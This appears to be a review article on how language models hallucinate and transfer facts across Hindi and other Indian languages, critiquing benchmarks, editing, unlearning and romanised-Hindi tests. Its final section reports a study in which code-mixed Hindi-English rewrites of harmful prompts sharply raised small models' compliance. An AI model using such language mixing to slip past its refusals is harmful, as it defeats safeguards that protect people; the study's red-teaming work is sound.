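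The method doesn't support this conclusion, because it doesn't test whether replies are true. The automatic measures compare each reply with the one in the original conversation, and small talk allows many good replies. A reply can also be bad without being false, as in one Hindi example where the question is how old someone's children are and GPT-3.5 replies that it would be happy to help answer it.

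The scores also conflict with one another. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o's Hindi replies scored 99.9 for factual consistency but 8.1 for whether they follow from the reference. On the same dataset, GPT-3.5 scored higher on the second measure in Hindi (55.1) than in Mandarin (26.8), the reverse of the main result. The paper also lists Qwen3 among the tested models in some places and the much older Qwen 1.5 in others.

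### Wrong facts and wrong languages

*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on Indian languages. It collects 36,047 questions in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English and tests 14 open models on 10,265 of them. The questions cover general and India-related facts, true-or-false statements, maths, reasoning and the order of historical events, among other tasks. Except in one category, the same questions appear in all five languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them, and bilingual reviewers checked about a tenth of the translations.

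The benchmark counts an answer in the wrong language as a "language hallucination", separate from factual hallucinations. It uses two scores from 0 to 1. For most tasks, the primary score requires an exact match with the reference answer. The corrected score allows small differences in spelling and accepts a right answer in the wrong language. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over all five languages, first with instructions in English and then in the language of the question.

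| Model | English instructions: wrong language | Primary | Corrected | Same-language instructions: wrong language | Primary | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.9% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 28.6% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.1% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 21.9% | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.0% | 0.41 | 0.58 | 18.3% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Krutrim 2 (Indian) | 28.2% | 0.29 | 0.49 | 17.9% | 0.29 | 0.48 |
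| Mistral NeMo 12B | 36.1% | 0.19 | 0.35 | 41.8% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 47.2% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 20.4% | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Writing the instructions in the same language as the question led to fewer answers in the wrong language for 11 of the 14 models, but lowered the primary score for 13. A developer who writes a Hindi chatbot's instructions in Hindi may therefore get fewer correct answers, even though more of them are in Hindi. The primary score fell less for the Indian models. Krutrim 2, one of the Indian models, did slightly better than GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 on facts about India but worse on general facts.

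The primary scores do not measure the rate of true statements. On general facts, they averaged 0.06 to 0.14 depending on the subject, compared with 0.34 to 0.51 for the corrected scores. Many answers must have been right or nearly right but worded differently from the reference or written in another language.

Wrong-language answers were most common on true-or-false questions, at over 50%. Many of these models probably wrote "True" or "False" in English, which is a fault but doesn't make the answer false. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a newer closed-book test of Indian languages, marks any answer in the wrong language as incorrect, so its scores count wrong-language answers together with false ones.

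Average scores on the true-or-false questions were between 0.45 and 0.59, depending on the subject. Guessing would give about 0.5, so we can learn little from these scores about what the models know in any language. Terdalkar and colleagues nevertheless describe true-or-false questions as the easiest category.

Hindi had the best overall results of the four Indian languages by a small margin, and Odia had the worst when the instructions were also in Odia. The gap with English was especially clear on questions that make no sense as asked, such as who the prime minister of Gujarat is (Indian states have chief ministers). A model should label such questions invalid. The average corrected score was 0.57 in English and around 0.38 in the Indian languages. Larger models were not reliably better at identifying invalid questions. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, often answered as though a false premise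 were true.

### False assumptions in health questions

Accepting a false premise in a health question can cause harm. *Safer in Translation?* (Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used 500 English questions about cancer, each based on a false belief, such as that a particular side effect is inevitable. Native speakers translated the questions into Hindi, Marathi, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu without making the false belief more obvious.

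GPT-4o graded each answer. It gave 1 if the answer identified and corrected the false belief, 0 if it did so only partly and −1 if it missed the belief altogether. The study reports two measures:

- The correction rate is the share of answers that scored 1.
- The correction score is the average grade multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

Since partial corrections count as zero, the correction score equals the percentage of beliefs corrected minus the percentage missed. Subtracting it from the correction rate therefore gives the share missed. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correction rate of 10.0% and a correction score of −69.2 in Tamil, so it missed

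10.0 − (−69.2) = 79.2%

of the false beliefs. The table gives the results for all three models, with the share missed calculated in this way.

| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo: corrected | Missed | GPT-4 Turbo: corrected | Missed | GPT-4o: corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 47.5% | 17.0% | 75.1% | 5.9% | 84.5% | 1.5% |
| Marathi | 22.0% | 62.2% | 73.3% | 17.0% | 78.0% | 8.8% |
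| Malayalam | 15.2% | 75.3% | 56.3% | 20.8% | 85.6% | 1.7% |
| Tamil | 10.0% | 79.2% | 45.7% | 26.1% | 85.3% | 3.8% |
| Telugu | 14.4% | 68.4% | 51.0% | 21.1% | 82.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected almost five times as many false beliefs in Hindi as in Tamil, while the newer, more capable GPT-4o corrected about the same number in both. A developer who used the older model to save money would have put Tamil speakers at much greater risk than Hindi speakers.

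The paper also reprints results from the original English test, in which GPT-4o corrected only 5.8% of the false beliefs. Palnitkar and colleagues didn't rerun the English questions and say the figures are not directly comparable, so the results don't show that GPT-4o was safer in Hindi. They still attribute the high scores in Indian languages partly to grammar that makes it easier to reject a premise.

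How the original test was built may be a better explanation. It is an adversarial set: a model answered draft questions and a judge checked the answers, so the set probably favours questions that fooled models in English. Translation could have removed what made those questions misleading, as it seems to have done with adversarial prompts in Hindi and Korean.

The grading also has problems. GPT-4o graded its own answers using instructions in only one language, and the researchers spot-checked its grades rather than checking them all. Some of the percentages, such as 84.5%, are impossible with exactly 500 graded answers, so the scores may leave out some answers.

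### Hindi answers grounded in a document

In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) gave three open models a passage and a question and told them to answer briefly from the passage alone. Llama 3.1 8B answered 86.4% of the English questions faithfully and 24.2% of the Hindi ones. The figures were 81.5% and 3.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 60.9% and under 1% for Mistral 7B.

These gaps are too large to trust. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B solved 62% of maths problems in Hindi, twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B. A model that can do this should find a short answer in a Hindi passage more than 3% of the time, and it would be odd for it to do so much worse than Llama.

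The grading is a likelier cause. Singh counted an answer as faithful if its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with a single reference answer, was at least 0.5. Suppose the reference is "1947". The answer "15 August 1947" contains the reference, but only one of its three words matches, so its F1 is

2 × (1/3) × 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

and it only just passes. "On 15 August 1947" scores 0.4 and counts as a hallucination. A correct answer in English to a Hindi question could score zero. Singh expects such errors to affect all languages similarly, but wrong-language answers would make them much more common in Hindi. The questions also differ, because nearly half of the 2,242 Hindi ones come from a dataset that Singh did not use in English.

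Human grading would avoid this problem but is rare. *Acharya 2.0* (2026) describes a tutor that answers students' questions in Hindi from documents. Three native speakers graded 50 answers from versions built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The Mistral version did better on most measures, but the sample is too small to estimate how often either version invents something. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) covers English and Hindi conversations in which the model cites a supplied passage, but much of its Hindi data is machine-translated.

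### Questions and documents in different languages

Many people who ask a question in Hindi need information that exists only in English. The system then has to find an English document, interpret it and answer in Hindi, and each step can introduce errors.

Search may miss a relevant document if it is in a different language from the question. Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) found in *Faux Polyglot* that models favour information in the language of the question, both when they select documents and when they write the answer. If a Hindi page and an English page disagree, the same question asked in Hindi and in English could therefore get different answers, even if each answer accurately reflects one of the pages.

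If the system does find an English document, the model may answer in English. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) measured this for Llama 3 8B. When the model had to answer in Chinese, 98.1% of its answers on one dataset were in Chinese if the documents were Chinese, and 88.3% if they were English. When it had to answer in English, at least 99.8% of its answers were in English whatever the language of the documents. The study did not include Hindi, but *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found that models are much less reliable at replying in the requested language when that language is low-resource.

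Supplying relevant documents does not always make up for a model's weak factual knowledge in a small language, and can even make its answers worse. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Mohan, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) report that multilingual systems often perform worse despite retrieving good documents, and link these failures to problems with scripts and to knowledge conflicts, in which a document disagrees with what the model learned in training. *Cross Lingual Transfer in Tulu Legal Comprehension* (2026) reports knowledge conflicts caused by retrieved text in Tulu, a low-resource language of southern India.

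### What current models score

Most of these results come from obsolete models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are several generations old, as are the Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Aya-23 models. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models are newer, but later versions have replaced them too.

Newer commercial models make up much less information in English. In *HALC-Bench*, Dilmegani (2026) asked models for a figure that a long document did not contain, to see whether they would make up evidence for it. On 204 questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%. The test has no Hindi version.

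*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search, including GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini 3 models. Over two weeks in February 2026, the chatbots were asked 2,100 questions about that day's reports from six regional BBC services, including BBC Hindi. The best answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but this figure covers all six services, so the Hindi score could be lower. Multiple-choice questions also don't measure the accuracy of the extra claims that models add to longer answers.

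Anthropic's strongest models score almost as well in Hindi as in English on general knowledge, so their Hindi gaps are probably smaller than the large ones found in older models. No one appears to have published a count of unsupported statements in long Hindi answers from any current leading model. Few results exist for Odia, Sindhi and smaller languages, even from older models.

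## Whether facts and accuracy training carry from English to other languages

Llama 3 70B places Dijon in France when asked in English, but in Brazil when asked in Hindi. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) reports this example from a test of 14 open models on about 800 questions in 13 languages, including Hindi and Nepali. Counting false statements doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it.

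In this case, the model mistook the Devanagari spelling of Dijon for part of "Rio de Janeiro", which suggests that it went wrong at the name, before it had to recall anything about the city. Languages written in Latin letters avoid much of this problem. Swahili and Turkish did about as well as languages with more training text, which Aggarwal and colleagues attribute to their Latin script.

The answer to every question is a country, such as the one where a landmark is or where an artist comes from. The models did much better when the question was in a language of that country, such as a Hindi question about Mumbai. Llama 3 70B got 2.4% of these questions wrong and 9.9% of the others. Gemma 2 2B got 10.0% and 45.8% wrong. In the group of languages that includes Hindi, the average error rate over all 14 models was 26.7% on these questions and 50.5% on the others.

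Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models store many facts separately for each language. But guessing could explain part of the gap. A model that answers "India" whenever it is unsure in Hindi will get many questions about India right without knowing the facts.

### Where recall fails inside the model

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) looked for the point at which a model loses a fact it can give in English. The study tested two older models, Llama 2 7B and BLOOM 560M, on 2,619 facts, but not in Hindi. It used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state after each layer into words, as if that layer were the last.

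In Llama 2, the right answer rose towards the top of the model's ranking of possible answers between layers 12 and 28, usually in English. After that, the model switched to the language of the question. When the researchers asked for the capital of Canada in Chinese, "Ottawa" ranked highest in the middle layers, but the model's final answer was the Chinese word for Toronto. Averaged over all the questions the model got wrong, a wrong answer likewise overtook the right one in the final layers.

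To test whether the switch causes the errors, Wang and colleagues skipped most of it. They replaced the last layers with a simple linear function, which they fitted for each language on questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. In Llama 2 this removed

(76.1 − 71.5) / (100 − 71.5) ≈ 16%

of the errors, and in BLOOM about 15%. The switch therefore causes some of the failures. The remaining errors may come from facts the models never learned, from misread names, or from switching errors that a linear function is too simple to fix.

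### Consistent and wrong

If a model stores facts in a form that all its languages share, it should give the same answers in all of them. Researchers therefore often measure consistency, but a consistent model is not necessarily an accurate one. Aggarwal and colleagues' transfer score shows the problem:

transfer score = 2 × ( 1 / (1 + |a − b|) − 1/2 )

Here a is the error rate on questions in a language of the country concerned, and b is the error rate on the other questions. Phi-3.5, a 4-billion-parameter model, got 42% and 70% wrong, so its transfer score is 2 × (1/1.28 − 0.5) ≈ 0.56. Gemma 2 2B got 10% and 46% wrong and scores 0.47. Phi-3.5 made far more errors of both kinds but has the better transfer score because its two error rates are closer together. A model that was wrong about everything in every language would get the maximum score of 1, so the researchers combine the transfer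 score with one for accuracy. Gemma scores higher on the combined measure (0.47 against 0.30).

A tendency to answer "true" or "false" regardless of the facts can also distort comparisons between languages. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata, an open database, and made four false versions of each by swapping the subject or the object. Models then judged the statements in eight languages, not including Hindi. The table uses the false statements in which a similar subject replaced the original.

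| Model | True accepted: English | German | Korean | False rejected: English | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.8% | 50.0% | 40.1% | 84.2% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 72.2% | 67.2% | 86.8% | 87.6% | 84.8% |

Llama mostly answered "true" in Korean, accepting about 70% of the false statements. Its higher score on true statements in Korean than in English therefore doesn't show that it was more accurate in Korean. Qwen3, by contrast, rejected most true statements in Korean.

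Park and colleagues report that the sharp drop on false statements in Korean and Japanese appears in Llama and Mistral Nemo but not in Gemini or Qwen3. If we average the rates for true and false statements, so that a model giving the same answer every time would score 50%, all three models in the table score lower in Korean than in English, Llama by 19 points, Qwen3 by 8 and Gemini by 5. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean, and Gemini had an advantage because it wrote the test sentences.

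The study also measures a model's consistency between two languages by dividing the number of statements it judges correctly in both by the number it judges correctly in at least one. A model that always answered "false" would score 1, the highest possible score, on false statements even if it knew none of the facts.

### Fine-tuning on facts in English

Developers who want to teach a model about a subject often have training examples only in English. In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training helps in other languages. They fine-tuned Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 English questions and answers about Singaporean culture, along with general English instructions. They then asked the models questions in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language experts accepted only answers that were complete and free of factual errors.

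The paper's own method adds two training steps. The first trains the model on translated sentences and paragraphs so that it represents a text and its translation similarly, and unrelated texts differently. The second trains it to outline its reasoning in English, write a short English answer, and then give the final answer in the language of the question. The table shows the share of error-free answers.

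| Training | Gemma 7B: Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Llama 3.1 8B: Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English examples only | 9% | 16% | 1% | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| English examples, with retrieval | 53% | 50% | 30% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| Reasoning in English | 48% | 55% | 38% | 50% | 41% | 43% |
| Full method | 71% | 66% | 60% | 74% | 63% | 55% |

The models fine-tuned on English examples did not give good answers in Tamil, but the facts may still have transferred. More than 90% of the bad Tamil answers had nothing to do with the question, so the models could hardly answer in Tamil at all. The study gives no scores from before fine-tuning, so the English training may even have made their Tamil worse. Without this training, Llama 3.1 70B gave error-free answers to 24% of the Tamil questions and 85% of the English ones.

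The gains from the full method also have more than one possible cause. The method included 3,000 examples about Singapore for each language pair, so the models practised answering such questions in Tamil as well as reasoning in English. The share of error-free answers rose by 62 percentage points for Gemma in Chinese and by 70 for Llama, though Zheng and colleagues describe this as a reduction of up to 62% in hallucinations.

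To test retrieval, the team gave the English-trained model the two most relevant paragraphs with each question. They consider the Tamil results poor, but the share of error-free answers rose from 1% to 30%, a large gain for a method that needs no further training. They do not report combining retrieval with their own method, although a developer could use both.

### Training for the same answer in every language

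von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, compared several ways of making a model's answers agree across languages. They built 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, including Bengali but not Hindi, and trained two models with about 7 billion parameters. OLMo 2 had learned mostly from English text, while Qwen2.5 had seen much more in other languages. They used four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately.
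- DCO trains the model to divide its probability among the possible answers in the same way in every language.
- CM-Align treats the model's behaviour in English as the standard and trains the other languages to match it.
- Their version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards the model for being right in many languages at once.

With GRPO, the model makes eight attempts at each question, answering in all 12 languages each time. Each correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong option earns 0 even if the model picks it in every language, and an answer that isn't among the options loses half a point. If all 12 answers are correct, the model gets a bonus point, so the twelfth correct answer adds 2 points instead of 1. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

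To test whether the training carried over, the researchers asked the models Wang and colleagues' questions in ten languages absent from the training data, including Korean, Persian, Turkish and Dutch. The models had to write the answers themselves. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Training | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 35.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.0% | 39.9% |
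| DCO | 17.3% | 35.9% |
| CM-Align | 22.2% | 39.0% |
| GRPO | 19.2% | 44.0% |

Accuracy training can help in languages it did not include, but the best method depends on the model. Using English as the standard worked best for OLMo, whose English is much stronger than its other languages, while GRPO worked best for Qwen2.5. GRPO's effect on OLMo also varied by language, raising accuracy by 12.6 points in Catalan but lowering it by 2.1 points in Greek.

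All four methods used questions in 12 languages, so this is not a test of transfer from English alone. It also doesn't show whether training in Bengali helps in Hindi, because none of the ten languages is Indian.

DCO made OLMo more consistent in its errors as well as in its correct answers. The share of facts the model got right in all 12 languages rose from 1.7% to 6.4%, while the share it got consistently wrong rose from 1.5% to 4.1%. Von Rad and colleagues warn that better recall across languages could spread false or biased beliefs in the same way.

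Continued pretraining on 235.5 million tokens, mostly translated talks, lowered accuracy in the ten languages by 5 points in OLMo and 12 in Qwen2.5. OLMo's multiple-choice scores held up much better, so the extra text probably disrupted how it generates answers more than its factual knowledge.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

A model that can't recall a fact in Hindi could still avoid a false statement by abstaining. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether abstention methods developed for English also work in seven South Asian languages: Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada. The study measured abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which a model either answers correctly or abstains when its answer would have been wrong.

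The methods did worse in these languages, by up to 20.5%. One method prompts the model to state its confidence and has it abstain when that confidence is below a threshold. With Aya 13B, a multilingual model, this method's abstention accuracy was 61.3% in languages with plenty of text and 48.6% in the South Asian ones. In the South Asian languages, the model gave the same confidence, such as 0.8, for almost every question, so no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones.

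Feng and colleagues had more success when the model commented on its own answer in three related languages before deciding whether to abstain. On a general-knowledge test, GPT-4 scored 67.8% in the South Asian languages with this method and 61.7% when it wrote the comments in English. These scores can mislead, because a model that knew only 35% of the answers could reach 65% by abstaining every time.

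*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) instead uses agreement between languages to decide whether a model should answer. It translates a question into six other languages, has the model answer each version and translates the answers back. If the answers differ too much, the model abstains. Compared with the best baseline result, Duwal reports gains of 71% in Bengali, 21% in Indonesian, 20% in Swahili and 15.5% in English, and losses of 25% in Yoruba and 12% in Japanese. Poor machine translation might explain the loss in Yoruba.

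The reported gains are unreliable because Duwal scored the two sides differently. The ordinary result is the share of questions answered correctly. The result for the new method also gives credit for justified abstentions:

score = (correct answers + justified abstentions) / all questions × share of questions answered

Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 questions, 50 of them correctly, and 45 of its 50 abstentions are justified. Its score is 95/200 × 150/200 ≈ 36%, although it answered only 25% of the questions correctly. The ordinary results also look too low. In Bengali, all five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the automatic grading probably missed correct answers.

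Both studies tried to improve abstention in models that were already trained. Neither trained a model to say "I don't know" in English alone and then tested it in Hindi, and no one else appears to have published that experiment. Refusal training carries over unevenly, and abstention could be harder to transfer because the model has to estimate whether it can answer correctly in each language.

### Correcting a single fact in English

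Developers can also correct one fact at a time through knowledge editing. *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) counts an edit as successful across languages only if the new answer appears in the other language and answers about unrelated facts stay the same. Banerjee and colleagues noted that English edits often fail in low-resource languages, and newer experiments help explain why.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues edited facts in English in Llama 3.1 8B (*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, November 2026). On one dataset, edits made with a method called AlphaEdit succeeded 97.0% of the time in English, 89.6% in German, 58.7% in Hindi and 54.1% in Urdu. An edit counted as a success if the model then assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The Hindi figure may overstate the effect, because if the model had never learned a fact in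 Hindi, it might have assigned the new answer a higher probability even before the edit.

These editing methods treat part of a layer as a memory. The subject of a question, such as a person's name, produces a list of numbers called a key, and the layer turns the key into another list, called a value, which leads to the answer. An English edit changes the value that the English key produces. The Hindi key is different, so only a fraction of the change reaches it:

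change in Hindi = α × change in English

If the two keys were identical, α would be 1. In German it reached about 0.4 at its best layer, but in Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 at every layer.

The change can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose a value has only two numbers, the English edit changes it by (10, 0), and the correct change for Hindi is (3, 9). With α = 0.08, the Hindi value changes by (0.8, 0). Even if α were 0.3, the change would be (3, 0), and the 9 would still be missing. Verma and colleagues found that this missing part was the main obstacle. When they trained the model to make its keys more alike across languages, α rose substantially, but the edits carried over only somewhat better and the model lost some general ability.

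In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) found almost no transfer of edited facts between English and Chinese. They edited 1,000 facts, many about Chinese history and literature. In Llama 3 8B, edits made in English with the MEMIT method scored 75.5% in English and 44.4% in Chinese. Edits made in Chinese scored 63.2% in Chinese and 19.6% in English.

The test gives credit for each matching token, so a model can score points without learning the new fact, and the 44.4% may not reflect partial transfer. Another editing method, PMET, scored about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English whichever language the researchers edited, so it probably had little effect on the model. If those are roughly the scores of an unedited model, almost nothing carried over in either direction with MEMIT. Editing each fact in both languages worked much better, with scores of 63.2% in Chinese and 72.7% in English. A developer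 correcting a fact for Hindi speakers would probably need to edit it in Hindi too.

### False facts that spread between languages

False information can spread between languages more easily than these edits. In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) added false details to 100 news stories and wrote 20 versions of each. They trained each copy of Llama 3 8B on the false stories in only one of nine languages, including English, Urdu and Hausa, along with five times as many true articles in English. They then asked the copies 100 questions about the false details in all nine languages.

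When the question was in the same language as the false stories, at least 60 of the 100 answers repeated the false detail. When the two were in different languages that both have plenty of text, the number was often above 40. False stories in Hausa led to 82 false answers in Hausa but at most 11 in any other language. A copy of the model trained only on true news gave almost no false answers, so the questions themselves did not cause the false answers.

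The training method may explain why the results differ from those of editing. An edit changes a few layers using a single statement, whereas this training presented each false story 20 times in different words. It also included true English articles about the same events, which could have helped the models connect the false details to English.

Lu and Koehn then tried to remove the false stories through unlearning, which trains a model to make some texts less likely while keeping others likely. When the stories were in another language, unlearning in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions. But it removed only about 55% of the false answers to questions in the language of the stories, and further training did not help. In some low-resource languages, particularly Armenian, false answers increased. A developer who checked only in English would think the problem was nearly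 solved. *μ²-Bench* (2026), a test for unlearning in several languages, cites another study that also found English-only unlearning insufficient.

Unlearning in the original language removed 97% of the false answers in that language but raised the number in English by 11%. The researchers also tried unlearning in 20 other languages, including Hindi. This worked in the three of those languages they checked, but false answers rose by 30% in English and 117% in the low-resource languages outside the 20. Only unlearning in a mixture of English and the original language removed nearly all the false answers in every language tested, so a developer would first have to find out which language the false information came from.

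## Tests with Hinglish and romanised Hindi

Most of the Hindi tests so far used Devanagari, but many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters and mix in English words. The table shows one harmless question, "What do I have to do to get this loan?", in three forms. The Hinglish version comes from *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026).

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | इस ऋण के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा? |
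| Romanised Hindi | Is rin ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |
| Hinglish | Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |

Romanised Hindi is Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Hinglish replaces some Hindi words with English ones, and people, including researchers, write it in both Latin and Devanagari script.

Hindi speakers often type in Latin letters or mix in English out of habit, not to trick a model. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, sampled WhatsApp messages to an Indian health service for mothers and pregnant women. Of 860 messages in Hindi, 702 (82%) were in Latin letters, compared with 39% of those in Marathi. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a 2014 study in which native Hindi speakers wrote 93% of their social media posts in Latin letters and 3% in Devanagari. That study looked at mixed-language content, so the 93% figure may be too high for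 Hindi in general. In *Introducing IndQA*, OpenAI lists Hinglish alongside 11 languages in a test of Indian culture because people often switch languages in conversation.

Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling. One user of the health service typed "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye" to ask what to do in the eighth month of pregnancy. The message spells the word for "what" as both "kya" and "ky", and shortens "karna" (to do) to "krna". A tokeniser may split each spelling differently, so the model has fewer examples of each to learn from. Some romanised words also look English, such as "is" in the table, which means "this".

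Labelled natural text for training is also scarce, so researchers generate mixed text artificially, according to the survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026). Using Latin letters can help, though. Tokenisers built mainly for English often break Devanagari into meaningless fragments, and the survey cites work in which romanised examples improved results for languages in other scripts.

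### General ability

Indi-RomCoM measures how well models follow romanised, mixed-language instructions. Das and colleagues took 700 English tasks, including maths problems, word analogies and judging whether a review is positive. They mixed each task with each of Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil at three levels, giving 8,400 test items. The table gives average accuracy over the four languages for six of the 19 models.

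| Model | English | Light mixing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.7% | 63.4% | 61.9% | 61.2% |
| Sarvam-30B | 64.2% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61.4% | 56.2% | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1% | 48.6% | 47.8% | 47.9% |
| Mistral 3B | 37.2% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.5% | 34.7% | 34.0% | 33.8% |

Most models lost accuracy, and Hindi had the best results of the four languages. Most of the loss comes at the lightest level of mixing, where Claude lost 5.3 of its 7.5 points, although Das and colleagues describe a severe decline as mixing increases. The levels also differ less than their labels (25%, 50% and 75%) suggest, averaging 0.25, 0.29 and 0.36 on the paper's own index of mixing. The table omits three other models because their scores are identical in every column, presumably through a copying error.

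Toxic text detection was one of the tasks on which models did worst, with most scoring below 50%. Das and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise harm in mixed language. However, guessing between "toxic" and "non-toxic" should score about 50%, and answers had to match the expected label exactly. Some answers may therefore have been marked wrong because of their format.

The study also reports that Llama 3.1 8B replied mainly in English 99.7% of the time, despite an instruction to reply in the style of the question. This figure is doubtful because models that the team had fine-tuned on mixed text scored 99.9% on the same measure, which the team attributes to the models' use of Latin letters. The measure may have counted romanised Hindi as English.

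Newer models can write romanised Hindi fairly reliably. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) had four models convert 142 English questions and answers into romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. Some of the converted answers were invalid, for example because they were left in English or contained Indian script. In Hindi, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced no invalid answers, Qwen3.5 35B produced 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 10. In Kannada, Qwen produced 20 and Gemini 19. The models only had to convert existing answers, so this does not test whether they can answer a romanised question correctly.

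### Health messages in two scripts

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models could sort real health messages by urgency. The messages were in Hindi, four other Indian languages and Nepali. Each model had to label a message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The table averages the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 80B over all six languages.

| Message and label | Native script | Latin letters |
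|---|---|---|
| Emergency, labelled correctly | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency, labelled non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency, labelled too vague | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled correctly | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled too vague | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models caught emergencies about equally often in both scripts, and they mistook an emergency for a routine question less often in Latin letters. Most of the accuracy lost in Latin letters was on messages that were not urgent. The results in the table therefore support a milder conclusion than that of Khullar and colleagues, who call the gap between scripts a critical safety liability. However, the models also called more emergencies too vague in Latin letters, which could delay care.

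Different people wrote the messages in each script, so the messages may differ in other ways. To rule this out, the team had GPT-4o translate 453 English health prompts into both scripts. Scores were still 5.4 points lower on average in Latin letters, so the script itself makes a difference.

The kind of error varied by language. GPT-5.1 reviewed the reasoning that Qwen3 32B had written before each wrong label on a romanised message, and judged that Qwen had understood the message in 73% of the Hindi errors but only 26% of the Telugu ones. More romanised text in training might therefore fix many of the Telugu errors but fewer of the Hindi ones. Garg and colleagues' results in Kannada suggested a similar problem to the Hindi errors, in which the model could recognise that a request was harmful but failed to act on that recognition.

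Converting the messages into native script removed most of the gap. Qwen3 80B's overall score on romanised messages rose from 70.5 to 78.0, almost the same as its 78.2 on messages originally in native script. But when GPT-4o converted every romanised message and reasoned about it before choosing a label, the share of emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. When it used this procedure only for messages it had initially labelled too vague, the share rose to 69.3%.

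### Harmful requests in mixed language

The main safety study is *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested three small models with harmful English prompts and with versions of those prompts that mixed English with Hindi or one of nine other languages. A program produced the mixed versions, with a target of 40% English. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful.

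One set of prompts covers general harms, such as extremism and political corruption, and the other covers locally sensitive subjects, such as caste discrimination in India. The table shows compliance rates.

| Model | General, ten languages: English | Mixed | Local, ten languages: English | Mixed | Local, Hindi only: English | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% | 45.0% | 72.2% |
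| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% | 80.0% | 93.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% | 75.0% | 86.3% |

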